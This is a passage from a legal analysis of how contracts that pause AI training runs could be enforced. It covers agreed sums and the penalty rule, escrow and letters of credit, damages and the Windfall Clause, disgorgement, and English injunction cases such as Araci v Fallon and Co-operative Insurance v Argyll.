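The penalty rule applies only to sums due on breach, which can produce odd results. In Bridge v Campbell Discount (1962), a man gave up a van he was buying on hire purchase, and the finance company demanded two-thirds of the price. The House of Lords decided that he had broken the contract and so could rely on the penalty rule. Lord Denning said it was absurd to protect a customer who breaks his contract but make one who lawfully ends it pay the full sum.

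#### When a court will not accept the label

A drafter cannot turn a penalty into an option by calling it an option. The Restatement's commentary warns that parties sometimes disguise a penalty as an alternative performance, and says courts should look at the substance of the agreement. In Blank v Borden, the court asked whether the person paying had a realistic and rational choice when the parties made the contract.

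A $5 billion fee could pass that test. A developer expecting to gain $8 billion from training might sensibly pay it, and one expecting to gain $3 billion would pause. A $50 billion fee would almost certainly fail, because nobody would expect the developer to choose to pay it, and a judge would treat it as a penalty for breaking a ban on training.

A fee can therefore be large, but it cannot safely be so large that the developer would never pay it. A fee is a poor tool for a holder that wants to rule out training altogether, but it suits an investor that would accept the money, or a rival that wants to discourage training unless the new model is unusually valuable.

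The parties could support the fee with forecasts showing when the developer might choose to pay it. They could also charge by the amount of computation, so that larger runs cost more. The contract must avoid describing the run as forbidden or the payment as compensation for breach. If the example covenant kept its $5 billion clause and added a statement that training was optional, the developer could argue that the parties had really agreed to a prohibition.

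### A deposit or money in escrow

If the contract still includes a promise not to train, the parties can secure the agreed sum by having the developer pay it in advance to an independent escrow agent. The agent would return the $5 billion to the developer after 12 months, or pay it to the holder if the developer trained. The holder would not have to find the developer's assets or worry about its insolvency.

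English law has long allowed the seller of a house to keep the buyer's deposit if the buyer withdraws, even if the seller loses nothing. Judges accept this exception to the penalty rule because it is old, but they limit it. Estates Gazette's *Workers Trust & Merchant Bank Ltd v Dojap Investments Ltd* reports a Privy Council appeal over a property auction in Jamaica in October 1989. Dojap agreed to pay J$11.5 million within 14 days and put down a 25% deposit. Its bank offered the balance on conditions that the seller would not accept. Four days after the deadline, the seller cancelled the sale and kept the J$2.875 million deposit. Dojap sent the full balance with interest three days later, and the seller returned the cheque the next day.

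The Privy Council ordered the seller to return the deposit, less any loss it proved. The customary figure was 10%, and a seller who wanted more had to show special circumstances. Jamaican banks commonly demanded between 15% and 50%, but this did not justify a larger deposit, because a powerful group of sellers could then avoid the penalty rule through its own practice. The seller could not keep even 10%, because the contract had never asked for a reasonable deposit.

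A pause covenant has no sale price on which to base the customary 10%. Even if a court used the $250 million the fund paid for the promise, 10% would be only $25 million. The $5 billion is better described as security for the developer's performance, and the Privy Council treated the forfeiture of such security as a penalty. After the 2015 decisions, an English judge would probably ask whether keeping the money was out of all proportion to the holder's legitimate interest. Escrow therefore does little to make an excessive sum valid, though it makes a valid one easier to collect. An American court would also look at the amount, not where the money was held.

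#### Relief against forfeiture

English judges have a separate power to relieve a party from losing property it put up as security. They usually use it to give that party more time to do what it promised. Under Shiloh Spinners v Harding (1973), an important question is whether the party holding the security can still get what the forfeiture was meant to secure. The power covers rights in property, and the House of Lords refused in The Scaptrade (1983) to extend it to an ordinary contract for the use of a ship.

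A developer that had placed shares or patents in escrow would have a better argument for relief from forfeiture than one that had only promised cash. Large companies can obtain this relief. In Cukurova v Alfa Telecom (2013), the Privy Council allowed a Turkish group to recover valuable shares that its lender had taken in enforcing a loan of about $1.35 billion, on condition that the group paid what it owed.

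A broken pause is harder to put right than a late payment. An offer by the developer to delete the model and pause for another 12 months might persuade a judge if the run was an accident and nobody had used the model. If the developer had already released the model, or used it to improve another system, the holder could no longer get the pause it had bargained for.

#### Getting the money into the account

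The parties should fund the escrow account before the covenant takes effect. In April 2020, King Crude and other buyers agreed to buy three ships for $17.4 million, $19.4 million and $12.6 million, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *King Crude Carriers SA and Others v Ridgebury November LLC and Others*. Steamship Mutual's *Deposit Denied* explains that the buyers had to pay 10% into escrow within three banking days of signing, once the account was confirmed open. Both sides had to supply the documents needed to open it. The buyers breached their contracts, and the account was never confirmed open.

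In November 2025, the UK Supreme Court rejected the sellers' argument that the buyers could not avoid paying the deposits through their own breach. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Paying the price* reports that the sellers could claim only damages, not the deposits themselves. This rule would badly weaken the charity's position. If the developer prevented the account from opening and then trained, the charity might have to prove the value of the deposit it had lost, and the developer would reply that a court would have ordered the deposit returned anyway.

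### A bond or a letter of credit

In a bond, a surety such as an insurance company promises to pay up to a stated amount if the developer does not perform. A $5 billion bond protects the holder if the developer runs out of money, but the holder cannot automatically collect the full amount under American law. Under section 356(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a penalty in a bond is unenforceable to the extent that it exceeds the loss caused by the developer's failure to meet the bond's condition.

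Under section 356(1), a court refuses to enforce an ordinary agreed sum that it finds unreasonable, whereas it can still enforce a bond up to the actual loss. If a forbidden run cost the rival $1 billion, it could collect $1 billion on a $5 billion bond. The investor could collect only the loss it proved, and the charity might receive nothing. This treatment of bonds continues the old Chancery practice.

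A standby letter of credit gives the holder much more control. It is a bank's own undertaking to pay when the holder presents specified documents. The bank checks that the documents match the letter and does not investigate whether the developer broke its contract. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the bank has a reasonable time, up to seven business days, to decide whether to pay. The parties could require an independent auditor's certificate that the developer had started a run above the threshold.

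Courts rarely stop payment under a guarantee payable on demand. In Edward Owen v Barclays Bank (1978), an English company had agreed to supply greenhouses to a Libyan customer and arranged such a guarantee. The customer seemed to be at fault, but the Court of Appeal refused to stop the payment. The main exception is fraud, which American courts also recognise. An English court may occasionally stop the holder of a guarantee from demanding payment if the underlying contract clearly forbids it, as the High Court did in Simon Carves v Ensus (2011).

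The developer can still sue the holder afterwards. In Cargill v Bangladesh Sugar (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a buyer that had called on a performance bond could not keep more than its actual loss unless the contract clearly said otherwise. If a court later decided that the $5 billion was a penalty, the holder would have to return the excess. A letter of credit changes who holds the money during the dispute and who has to sue, but it does not make a penalty valid.

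That change is still valuable, because a commercial case can take years and a developer might settle for less than the full amount to avoid waiting. But a charity that spent the $5 billion on research and then lost would be insolvent, so it would need to set most of the money aside until the dispute ended.

The developer also has to pay for this security. If a bank charged 1% a year, a $5 billion letter of credit would cost $50 million a year, and the bank would probably demand collateral. A developer with most of its cash committed to chips and data centres might find this almost as burdensome as putting the whole sum in escrow.

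### Choosing between a price and an injunction

A bond, a letter of credit or an escrow account can back a developer's promise not to train while leaving that promise in force. So can the forfeiture of a benefit, if the contract also contains a separate promise not to train. A fee for the right to train is different because paying it makes the training lawful. A developer that pays a $5 billion fee has kept its contract, so the other party has no breach on which to base an injunction.

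Under section 361 of the Restatement, a court may order a party to keep its promise even though the contract sets liquidated damages for breaking it. If the contract instead gives the party a genuine choice between performing and paying, the court cannot take that choice away. The word "also" in the example covenant helps the holder show that the covenant offers no such choice.

A charity concerned only with safety would lose the most by agreeing to a fee, because with an injunction it could refuse any offer to end the pause. If the fund would accept $5 billion, the fee gives it what it wants without a trial over whether the sum is a penalty.

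The holder can keep a little control by requiring payment before the run starts. A developer that trained without paying would be training without permission and so in breach. The holder could then ask for an injunction, but the developer could end it by paying the $5 billion. A holder that wants a firmer limit could sell permission only for small runs above the threshold and hold the developer to an absolute promise not to start larger ones.

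It is less clear whether an investor can both enforce a forfeiture and obtain an injunction. Traynor upheld the condition in Ainslie partly because it left the partners free to compete, although the agreement contained a separate promise that the firm could have enforced by injunction. Seitz noted that some of Rutledge's share agreements also allowed injunctions and that nobody had enforced those provisions. If the investor withheld the reward while an injunction stopped the developer from training, the developer could argue that it had never been free to choose. The investor should put the promise and the reward in separate clauses, each able to survive without the other, and expect a Delaware judge to test whether the promise is reasonable before ordering a halt.

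## What the holder recovers if the sum is struck out: lessons from the Windfall Clause

If a court strikes out the $5 billion as a penalty, the promise not to train still binds the developer, and the holder can still sue for breach. But the holder then has to prove how much it lost because of the forbidden run. In rare cases it can instead claim some or all of the developer's gain.

Supporters of another promise by AI developers, the Windfall Clause, have already had to consider how little a court might award for breaking it.

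### The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, an AI developer would promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed a scale that works like income tax, with brackets set as shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A developer would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In the paper's example, a company that made a $5 trillion profit in a year when world output was $268 trillion would owe about $488 billion.

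In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) described a binding contract between a developer and a distributor, a body that would receive the developer's payments and spend them for the public good. They accepted that companies might escape through loopholes or accounting, or might simply refuse to pay, and that the Clause alone probably could not solve the problem of outright refusal. The distributor is in a similar position to the safety charity in the example covenant, because each holds a developer's promise for the benefit of other people.

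A law student later wrote a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether courts would enforce the Clause. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, the post on English law, listed the lack of valuable remedies as a problem with no easy fix, and a companion post explained why. The student advised supporters to get a barrister's opinion and shelved the project in 2023. The posts are not legal authority, but the main steps of their analysis rest on established cases.

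### Why damages for breaking the Clause could be small

Once a developer has made windfall profits, the distributor can claim its share as money owed. The claim is harder if the developer breaks the contract earlier, perhaps by selling its most promising technology to a company that never signed the Clause, because the distributor has then lost only a chance of future payments.

In English law, a party that breaks a contract pays only for losses that both sides could have expected when they made it. In Hadley v Baxendale (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, but he did not have to pay for the profits lost while the mill stood idle, because he had no reason to know that the mill had no spare. In The Heron II (1967), the House of Lords asked whether the loss was "not unlikely" to follow from the breach. When a loss depends on what would have happened without the breach,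 the judge values the chance of it happening, but ignores a chance that is only "remote speculation".

The student feared that judges would put a windfall in that last category. At today's level of world output, the 1% threshold means an annual profit of more than $1 trillion, and a claim that a developer was about to earn that much might sound absurd until it happened. The distributor would also need the developer's internal messages and technical records to prove its case, but the developer controls them and could leave its most important conversations unrecorded.

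A promise made purely as a gift would be even weaker, because a distributor that gave nothing in return could not obtain specific performance. *England & Wales & Windfalls* recommends that the distributor give something of value, that the parties sign the agreement as a deed, or both.

The student considered two ways to increase the damages. The first was for the contract to state that a windfall is not remote speculation. English courts sometimes hold parties to an agreed statement of fact even if it is untrue, a rule called contractual estoppel, so the developer might be unable to argue otherwise. But the student thought a court would probably treat the statement as a penalty, since it could make the developer liable for billions when the distributor would most likely have received nothing anyway. This is debatable because the statement fixes no sum and leaves the judge to value the chance,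 so the penalty rule may not apply.

The other proposal was expert determination, in which the parties choose specialists and agree to accept their decision. Courts rarely set such decisions aside, and a panel that understood AI might value the lost chance better than a judge. But experts disagree widely about the pace of AI progress, the developer would want sceptics on the panel, and it would know better than the panel what it was about to build.

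### What carries over to a pause

A pause covenant avoids some of these difficulties. To prove a breach, the holder only has to show that the developer started a run above the threshold within 12 months, which requires no forecast. The pause covenant is weaker in another respect, because the $5 billion is due only on breach and is therefore subject to the penalty rule. A windfall payment is a primary obligation, so the rule does not apply to it.

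The same problem of proof arises here, because the developer holds the logs that show how large a run was. English courts can make assumptions against a party that withholds evidence. In Armory v Delamirie (1721), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a shop to learn what it was, and the shop returned only the empty socket. The judge told the jury to assume that the missing stone was of the finest quality unless the shopkeeper produced it. A judge could make similar assumptions against a developer that had deleted its training logs.

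Expert determination suits a pause better than it suits a windfall. An engineer can calculate how much computation a run used, and an accountant can estimate how many customers the rival lost. But an expert applying ordinary principles would still value the charity's financial loss at nothing. If the contract told the expert to include harm to the public, the developer would argue that this was a penalty in another form.

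The student also advised developers outside England not to choose English law, partly because English judges are reluctant to recognise a general duty of good faith. That advice does not suit a charity with a pause covenant, because the favourable English test for agreed sums matters more to it. The student's solution to the good faith problem is still worth copying. The contract should state its purpose at the beginning and then expressly forbid the likely evasions.

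O'Keefe and colleagues proposed giving a third party a contractual right to monitor the fund's managers and sue them if they neglected its purposes. A similar right would help the charity too. Without one, a developer might offer the charity a donation in return for permission to train, and few outsiders would be in a position to object.

### Ordinary damages for each holder

In the earlier example, the forbidden run cost the rival $1 billion in profit. If the rival clearly lost business, an English judge would estimate the amount from the available evidence without expecting precise proof.

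American courts award lost profits only if the claimant proves them with reasonable certainty. In Kenford v County of Erie (1986), the county broke a contract to build a domed stadium, and the company that was going to run it claimed 20 years of lost profits. New York's Court of Appeals awarded none of them, because the forecast relied on too many assumptions about a stadium that had never existed. An established AI developer could compare its sales before and after the breach, but it would find it much harder to recover for customers it might have won years later.

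The rival must also take reasonable steps to limit its loss. If the developer deliberately carried out a forbidden training run, the breach would ordinarily be serious enough to let the rival end the contract and resume training. If the rival kept pausing, the developer could argue that the rival had caused much of its own later loss. The law of damages therefore encourages the rival to abandon its pause once it learns that the developer has done so.

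The investment fund that paid $250 million for the promise loses nothing on its other holdings unless an accident happens. It would then have to prove that the forbidden model caused the accident, and the developer would argue that such an unlikely loss was too remote under Hadley. A recital describing the fund's exposure would help the fund by showing that both sides had this loss in mind.

The fund could ask for its $250 million back instead. If the developer resumed training on the first day, the fund got nothing for its money, and a court in either country would probably order a refund. If the developer paused for nine months first, the fund could seek the $62.5 million it paid for the missing three months. Even that partial refund is uncertain in England, where courts traditionally refund a payment only if the payer received no part of what it paid for.

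The charity would normally receive only nominal damages, though English courts sometimes compensate non-financial losses. In Ruxley v Forsyth (1995), a builder made a swimming pool shallower than the contract required, which did not reduce the value of the property. The House of Lords upheld an award of £2,500 for the owner's lost enjoyment. The charity could argue that it also lost something it valued, but these awards are small and usually go to individuals. If it had provided safety auditing in exchange for the promise, it would do better to claim the wasted cost of that auditing.

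### When the developer must give up its profit

The leading English case on making a contract-breaker hand over his profit concerns George Blake, who worked for British intelligence from 1944 to 1961 and had promised in writing not to disclose official information. He passed secrets to the Soviet Union, went to prison, escaped in 1966 and fled to Moscow. In 1989 he sold his autobiography to a London publisher for advances totalling £150,000. The information in it was no longer secret by then, so the book caused the government no financial loss.

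In *Attorney General v. Blake and Another* (2000), the House of Lords awarded the government an account of profits, an order to hand over what a wrongdoer has gained. The award covered whatever Blake's publisher still owed him, about £90,000. The publisher had already paid him about £60,000.

Lord Nicholls said that a court could make this order for breach of contract only in exceptional cases, where the usual remedies were inadequate. He refused to set fixed rules, but suggested asking whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in preventing the defendant's profit-making activity and so in depriving him of the profit. It is not enough by itself that the breach was deliberate and cynical, or that the defendant did exactly what he had promised not to do.

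The charity has the best claim of the three holders under this test. Like the government, it has non-financial reasons for wanting the promise kept, and an injunction cannot undo a finished training run. But Blake's undertaking was close to a fiduciary duty, the strict loyalty a trustee owes, and disclosing the information was a crime, whereas a developer that trains a model is carrying on a lawful business.

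English courts have rarely ordered an account of profits in commercial cases since Blake. One exception is Esso v Niad (2001), in which a petrol station took Esso's support for a price-matching scheme and then charged more than the agreed prices. Esso could not show how many sales it had lost as a result, and the judge allowed it to claim the station's profits from the breach. A charity with matching covenants from several developers could argue that its position is similar to Esso's.

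#### A price for releasing the developer

English courts can also award negotiating damages, the price the claimant might reasonably have charged to release the defendant from its promise. The idea comes from Wrotham Park v Parkside Homes (1974), in which a builder put up houses in breach of a covenant that benefited a neighbouring estate. The estate lost no value and the judge was unwilling to have the houses demolished, so he awarded 5% of the builder's expected profit, even though the estate's owners would never have agreed to a release. The same percentage of an $8 billion gain would be $400 million.

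The UK Supreme Court restricted this remedy in *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018). Karen Morris-Garner had sold her half of One Step, a business that supported young people leaving care, for £3.15 million and promised not to compete for three years. She and a colleague had secretly set up another company, which began competing within months, and they later sold it for £12.8 million. An expert for One Step estimated its lost profits at £3.4 million to £4.6 million, and another estimated a reasonable release fee at £5.6 million to £6.3 million. The lower courts allowed One Step to choose the fee, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for an assessment of One Step's actual loss.

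Lord Reed held that a release fee is the right measure of damages only if the breach took away a valuable asset that the contractual right created or protected, such as control over the use of land or intellectual property. *The Damage in Negotiating Damages*, an article on the case, calls this a key finding. A High Court judge still treated Lord Reed's judgment as the leading authority in August 2024.

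The rival's claim closely resembles the one in One Step, because it lost profits to a competitor and has to prove them. The charity may have no asset that the pause protected. Lord Sumption would have allowed a release fee where the claimant's interest went beyond money, which would suit the charity, but the other justices agreed with Lord Reed's reasoning.

The charity might still obtain a release fee if it sued early. A court that refuses an injunction can award damages instead, under a power that dates from Lord Cairns' Act of 1858, and can base them on such a fee, as the judge did in Wrotham Park. The power applies only if the court had jurisdiction to grant an injunction when the claim began. A charity that sued in the third month and was refused an injunction could therefore ask for a share of the developer's profit, an option it would lose by waiting until the 12 months had expired.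 A charity relying on a deed alone would probably fail too, because it would not have obtained an injunction in equity.

#### Opportunistic breach in American law

American law has a more generous rule on paper. Section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment (2011) lets a claimant recover the other party's profit from a breach if the breach was deliberate and damages would not adequately protect the claimant. Damages are ordinarily inadequate if the claimant could not use them to buy a full equivalent of the promised performance elsewhere. The claimant must choose between the profit and damages.

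Breaching a pause agreement fits these conditions well. If the developer's board approved the training run, the breach is plainly deliberate, and the charity could not buy a substitute for this developer's pause from anyone else. But the Restatement does not bind courts, and few have applied section 39.

The US Supreme Court relied on section 39 in Kansas v Nebraska (2015), after Nebraska had used more than its share of a river under an agreement between the states. The water was worth more to farmers in Nebraska than in Kansas, so Nebraska could have paid for Kansas's loss and still profited. The Court awarded Kansas $3.7 million for its loss and a further $1.8 million from Nebraska's gain. However, the Court was using its special authority over disputes between states, and Justice Scalia objected that section 39 was a novel rule with little support in earlier cases.

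The US Supreme Court had reached a similar result in Snepp v United States (1980), which the House of Lords cited in Blake. A former CIA officer had published a book about Vietnam without the clearance he had promised to obtain, and the Court made him give up his earnings from it. Like Blake, he had held a position of trust, so the case offers limited help to a holder suing a commercial developer.

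Even a holder that met the conditions would have to show how much of the profit came from the breach. The developer would argue it could have trained the same model lawfully a year later and earned much of the money then.

### When breaking the promise pays

A developer that cares only about money will resume training if

gain > (probability of enforcement × award) + costs.

The probability of enforcement is the chance that the holder discovers the run, wins in court and collects the money. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the probability of all three is only about 51%. The costs include the developer's legal fees and any customers, staff or goodwill it loses by breaking its word.

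The table applies this formula to a training run that would gain the developer $8 billion. The probabilities are assumptions, and the last column leaves out the developer's costs.

| Award | Probability of enforcement | Expected payment | Expected gain left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreed sum of $5 billion | 50% | $2.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Rival's ordinary damages of $1 billion | 50% | $0.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
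| Release fee of $400 million | 50% | $0.2 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Nominal damages | 50% | Almost nothing | $8 billion |
| Surrender of all profit | 50% | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Surrender of all profit | 10% | $0.8 billion | $7.2 billion |

Breach is profitable in every row unless the costs are very large. With a 50% chance of enforcement, the award alone would have to exceed $16 billion to remove the incentive to breach, and a court would be much more likely to strike out an award that large as a penalty.

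A rival would do slightly better than the first row suggests, because it could still recover ordinary damages if the sum were struck out, while the charity could recover almost nothing. If the rival had an even chance of receiving the $5 billion and would otherwise be certain to receive $1 billion, the expected payment would be $3 billion, which still leaves the developer $5 billion ahead.

If the developer knew it would have to surrender all its profit, it would have no incentive to resume training, because it would lose the whole gain and still bear its costs. But courts order this so rarely that the chance may be closer to 10% than 50%. At 10%, the developer would resume unless it expected to lose more than $7.2 billion in fees, business and reputation.

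The $5 billion clause still deters less profitable runs. At a 50% chance of enforcement, a developer would not resume training unless it stood to gain at least $2.5 billion plus its costs. If an inspection right and a better-drafted clause raised that chance to 80%, the threshold would be $4 billion plus costs.

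## When an English court would order a halt: Araci v Fallon and Co-operative Insurance v Argyll

If having to pay money will not deter a developer from a profitable training run, the other party to the pause contract needs an injunction. English judges rarely order a company to carry on an activity, but they readily hold a party to a promise not to do something. The party seeking to enforce the pause therefore starts from a strong position, although a training run raises practical problems that the older cases did not.

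### The supermarket that closed

Argyll Stores ran a Safeway supermarket in a Sheffield shopping centre under a lease that lasted until 2014 and required it to keep the shop open during normal hours. The supermarket was the largest of about 25 shops and drew customers to the others. According to Estates Gazette's *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd*, it lost about £70,000 in a year, and in April 1995 Argyll announced that it would close the shop. The landlord wrote to protest and offered to discuss a temporary rent cut. The manager who should have answered had lost his job in the same reorganisation, and nobody replied. The shop closed on 6 May, and Argyll stripped out the fittings within two weeks.

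Argyll admitted the breach and agreed to pay damages. The trial judge refused to order it to reopen the shop. Refitting would have cost more than £1 million. The Court of Appeal ordered Argyll to trade until the lease ended or someone else took over the shop. Argyll soon found another company to take the lease, so the order never took effect. The parties continued to the House of Lords mainly over legal costs.

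In 1997 the House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision. Lord Hoffmann explained that the old objection about supervision was that the parties could keep returning to court for rulings on whether Argyll was doing enough, not that an official would have to stand in the shop. The lease did not specify how much trade Argyll had to do or how much of the floor it had to use.

A court can enforce such an order only by punishing contempt, and Lord Hoffmann thought this too severe a way to settle arguments about how to run a shop. The managers would make every decision under threat of punishment, and each complaint would become an expensive case. An award of damages would let the two companies end their dealings with each other.

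Lord Hoffmann also thought an order would be wasteful, because keeping the shop open might cost Argyll far more than closure cost the landlord. The landlord could then charge Argyll nearly the whole of that loss to release it from the order. He considered it unjust for a remedy to give a party more money than performance was worth to it. Both sides were large companies with purely financial interests, and both knew that courts usually awarded damages for this kind of breach. He accepted that a gross breach of personal faith, or an attempt to use the threat of breach as blackmail, might justify ordering performance.

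A developer could adapt much of this reasoning. An order to stop training would leave expensive chips idle, the parties might argue repeatedly about what the order allowed, and the rival could demand several times its own loss for agreeing to lift it.

### The jockey and the Derby

In April 2011 the jockey Kieren Fallon agreed to ride for the racehorse owner Vefa Araci for a year. He received £10,000 and other benefits, some valuable, according to 5RB's *Araci v Fallon*. He promised to ride Araci's horse Native Khan when asked, and not to ride against it in any race where Araci had asked him to ride it. On 30 May he texted to say that he would not ride Native Khan in the Derby on 4 June. He had agreed to ride a rival horse, Recital.

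Araci began proceedings on Wednesday 1 June, and Mr Justice MacDuff heard the application the next day. He refused it on Friday morning, as The 42 reported. The rest of the timetable comes from The In-House Lawyer's *Araci v Fallon* (2011). Araci lodged an appeal at 3pm on Friday, and two Court of Appeal judges heard it at 4pm. They granted the injunction at 9am on Saturday, seven hours before the race. Fallon did not ride, and Native Khan finished fifth under another jockey, one place ahead of Recital.

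The contract set an agreed sum of at least £30,000 for each race in which Fallon chose not to ride Araci's horse. Mr Justice MacDuff took this to show that the parties regarded money as an adequate remedy. Lord Justice Jackson disagreed, because the clause covered failing to ride for Araci, not riding against him. He doubted that any court could work out what the race would have been worth to Araci if Fallon had stayed out of it. Winning the Derby also brings prestige, and Fallon might not have been able to pay a large award.

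MacDuff had worried about Recital's owner, the people who had already placed bets, and the public's interest in seeing a champion jockey ride. The Court of Appeal thought none of this justified letting Fallon break his promise. Jackson called the order a "grievous blow" to Fallon but said he had brought it on himself. NIPC Law's *Injunctions* (2011) points out that the Court of Appeal very rarely overturns a judge's discretionary decision on an interim injunction.

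### Why a promise not to act is easier to enforce

The different results in Argyll and Araci stem from Doherty v Allman (1878), in which a landlord tried to stop a tenant from converting old store buildings into houses. Lord Cairns said that if the tenant had promised not to convert them, a court would have had "no discretion to exercise" and would have enforced what the parties had knowingly agreed, whatever the inconvenience and however small the damage. The lease contained no such promise, so his remark did not decide the case, but later judges treated it as authoritative.

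They also qualified it. Edwards (2019), in *Priyanka Shipping Ltd v Glory Bulk Carriers PTE Limited*, traced how they did so:

- In Sharp v Harrison (1922), the judge refused to order the removal of a window that a homeowner had put in without her neighbour's consent. It did no real harm, and the owner offered to keep frosted glass in it.
- In Warner Brothers v Nelson (1937), the studio stopped the actress Bette Davis from working for anyone else, but the judge stressed that he could limit the order to what was reasonable.
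- In Insurance Co v Lloyd's Syndicate (1995), the judge said that a claimant does not have to prove damage. He would refuse an injunction only if the claimant could prove none and the order would cause the defendant such hardship that granting it would be unconscionable.
- In P v D (2016), the Court of Appeal said that an injunction is the ordinary remedy and that the party who made the promise has to show why a judge should refuse it.

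Priyanka is closer to a training pause than a dispute over a horse race is. In April 2019 a company bought an old cargo ship for $9.6 million and guaranteed to scrap it and not trade it. Scrap prices then fell while freight rates rose. The company asked to be released, and when the seller's side refused, it carried coal on two voyages anyway. It booked a third the day before the trial.

The group that had operated the ship had a policy of scrapping its older vessels because an oversupply was keeping freight rates low. Edwards accepted that the seller could prove very little loss, but he granted the injunction because the seller had a legitimate commercial interest in reducing the oversupply, "if only by one vessel". The buyer faced a loss of about $760,000 if it scrapped the ship at once. Edwards thought this only showed that it had made a bad bargain, and it could have laid the ship up cheaply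 until prices improved. He later allowed the seller only nominal damages for the past voyages, according to WFW's *Commercial Disputes Weekly* (2019).

The decision helps answer the objection that one developer's pause achieves little while others go on training, because the judge held the buyer to its promise even though taking one ship out of a worldwide fleet also achieves little. The decision is less helpful to a rival developer seeking to enforce a pause, because competition law exists to prevent companies from reducing supply to raise prices. The ship's buyer never argued that its promise was illegal or a restraint of trade, but a developer sued by a rival certainly would. Jackson gave restraint of trade as an example of the special circumstances in which a judge may refuse an injunction.

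### Turning the covenant into an order

#### Counting the computation

Lord Hoffmann warned in Argyll that a term can be clear enough to support a claim for damages but too vague for an order backed by imprisonment. He relied on Redland Bricks v Morris (1969), where the House of Lords said a company ordered to do building work must know exactly what to tell its contractors.

A limit on computation is much more precise than a duty to stay "open for retail trade", provided the parties agree on what counts. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and the developer trains a model in six stages of 2 × 10^25 operations, each continuing from the last. Each stage uses a fifth of the permitted amount, but together they exceed it by 20%. The order should state whether to add the stages together, and whether to include failed runs, small experiments and the computation used to generate training data.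 If the covenant leaves these points open, a judge could still prohibit an obvious breach, such as a single run at five times the threshold.

#### Checking compliance

A ban on training needs less supervision than an order to run a shop, because the judge only has to decide whether the developer trained, not how well it performed a task. But it is harder for a judge to tell from the developer's logs whether it broke the ban than it was for the stewards at Epsom to see who was riding Recital.

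The holder could ask for an order requiring a named engineer to certify the computation used each week and allowing an independent expert to inspect the logs. A court could grant this more easily if the contract already provided for inspection. If the parties still needed a ruling every fortnight on what counted as training, the developer could fairly say that Lord Hoffmann's objection applied.

#### An order that closes the business

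A large developer could obey the order and use the idle chips to run its existing models. A new laboratory with no product would suffer much more, because training may be all it does and its investors might not wait for the halt to end.

Judges are cautious when an injunction would force someone to work for the claimant. In the High Court case *Boxxer Limited v John Wischhusen* (2025), a boxing promoter wanted to stop its head of boxing from working for a competitor until trial, and Mrs Justice Hill granted an interim injunction. Scottish Legal News' *English High Court grants interim injunction in contractual dispute* quotes her as saying that the question was whether the order would in fact compel him to return to his job, not whether he would suffer some hardship. A pause covenant doesn't oblige the developer to work for the holder, so even the new laboratory would have to show that the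 order was oppressive. Inconvenience and hardship are not enough under the principles Edwards set out. The laboratory would have a better case if the covenant had become far more damaging than anyone expected when the laboratory signed it.

The developer might also argue that an injunction would deprive the public of a better model's benefits, perhaps in medicine. In Shelfer v City of London Electric Lighting (1895), an electricity company whose engines were damaging a pub argued that it was providing a public service, but the Court of Appeal granted the injunction. Judges have since become more willing to consider the public interest in disputes between neighbours, but in P v D the Court of Appeal treated contractual promises differently because the defendant had chosen to make them.

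#### Runs already under way

Edwards let the ship finish its current voyage, because it was already carrying cargo, but not start the next one. A developer halfway through a training run would ask for the same exception. But finishing the run would give the developer everything the covenant was meant to stop it from getting. Engineers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so the developer could stop and later resume from the latest copy with most of its work intact.

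If the developer has already finished the model, the holder might want an order to delete it. Judges are much more reluctant to order someone to undo a breach than to forbid one. In Jaggard v Sawyer (1994), a couple had built a house that could be reached only by breaking a covenant and trespassing on a private road. The neighbour had threatened to seek an injunction but sued only once the work was well advanced. The Court of Appeal upheld an award of damages instead, because an injunction would have been oppressive. Lord Justice Millett suggested that a defendant who knowingly rushed the work to present the court with a finished building would get less sympathy. The same could apply to a developer that sped up training after receiving the holder's letter.

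The holder can also lose the injunction by appearing to want only money. In Gafford v Graham (1998), the claimant's solicitors had offered to settle for £100,800, and the Court of Appeal replaced his injunctions with damages. If an investor wrote to the developer offering to allow the run for $3 billion, the developer would have good reason to ask for damages instead of an injunction. For the same reason, the charity should refuse to name a price.

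### An interim order before trial

The pause lasts only 12 months, and an ordinary trial might come too late to protect any of it. The holder would therefore ask for an interim injunction. Judges usually apply the test from American Cyanamid v Ethicon (1975), a dispute over a patent for surgical stitches. They take it in steps:

1. The judge asks whether there is a serious question to be tried. The holder has to show a real claim, and the judge does not resolve conflicting evidence. An internal email describing a run above the threshold would be enough.
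2. The judge asks whether damages would adequately compensate the holder for what happens before trial, and whether the developer could pay them. If so, the judge will normally refuse the order, however strong the claim looks.
3. If damages would not be adequate, the judge asks whether the holder could compensate the developer should the order turn out to be wrong. If it could, the developer's possible losses are no reason to refuse.
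4. If there is doubt about either side's compensation, the judge considers the balance of convenience, meaning which course carries the lower risk of injustice. When the arguments are evenly matched, the judge tends to preserve the existing state of affairs. Only as a last resort does the judge compare the strength of the two cases, and only if one is clearly stronger on undisputed evidence.

At the second step, the developer would argue that the rival's lost sales are an ordinary commercial loss and that a company with tens of billions in revenue can pay for them. Araci worried that Fallon might not be able to pay. The rival has less reason to worry about that, so it would have to argue that its loss is hard to measure. The charity passes this step more easily, because no award of money would give it the pause.

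The rule about preserving the existing state of affairs favours a holder who applies as soon as it learns of the run, because the existing state is then the pause. If the holder first spends two months exchanging letters, the developer can say that training has become the existing state.

#### Clear breaches

A holder with a clear case can avoid most of this test. Lord Justice Elias said in Araci that where the breach of a negative covenant is clear, the balance of convenience is "immaterial", even before trial. He said the adequacy of damages is generally not relevant either, but Edwards was prepared to consider damages when deciding whether an injunction would be oppressive.

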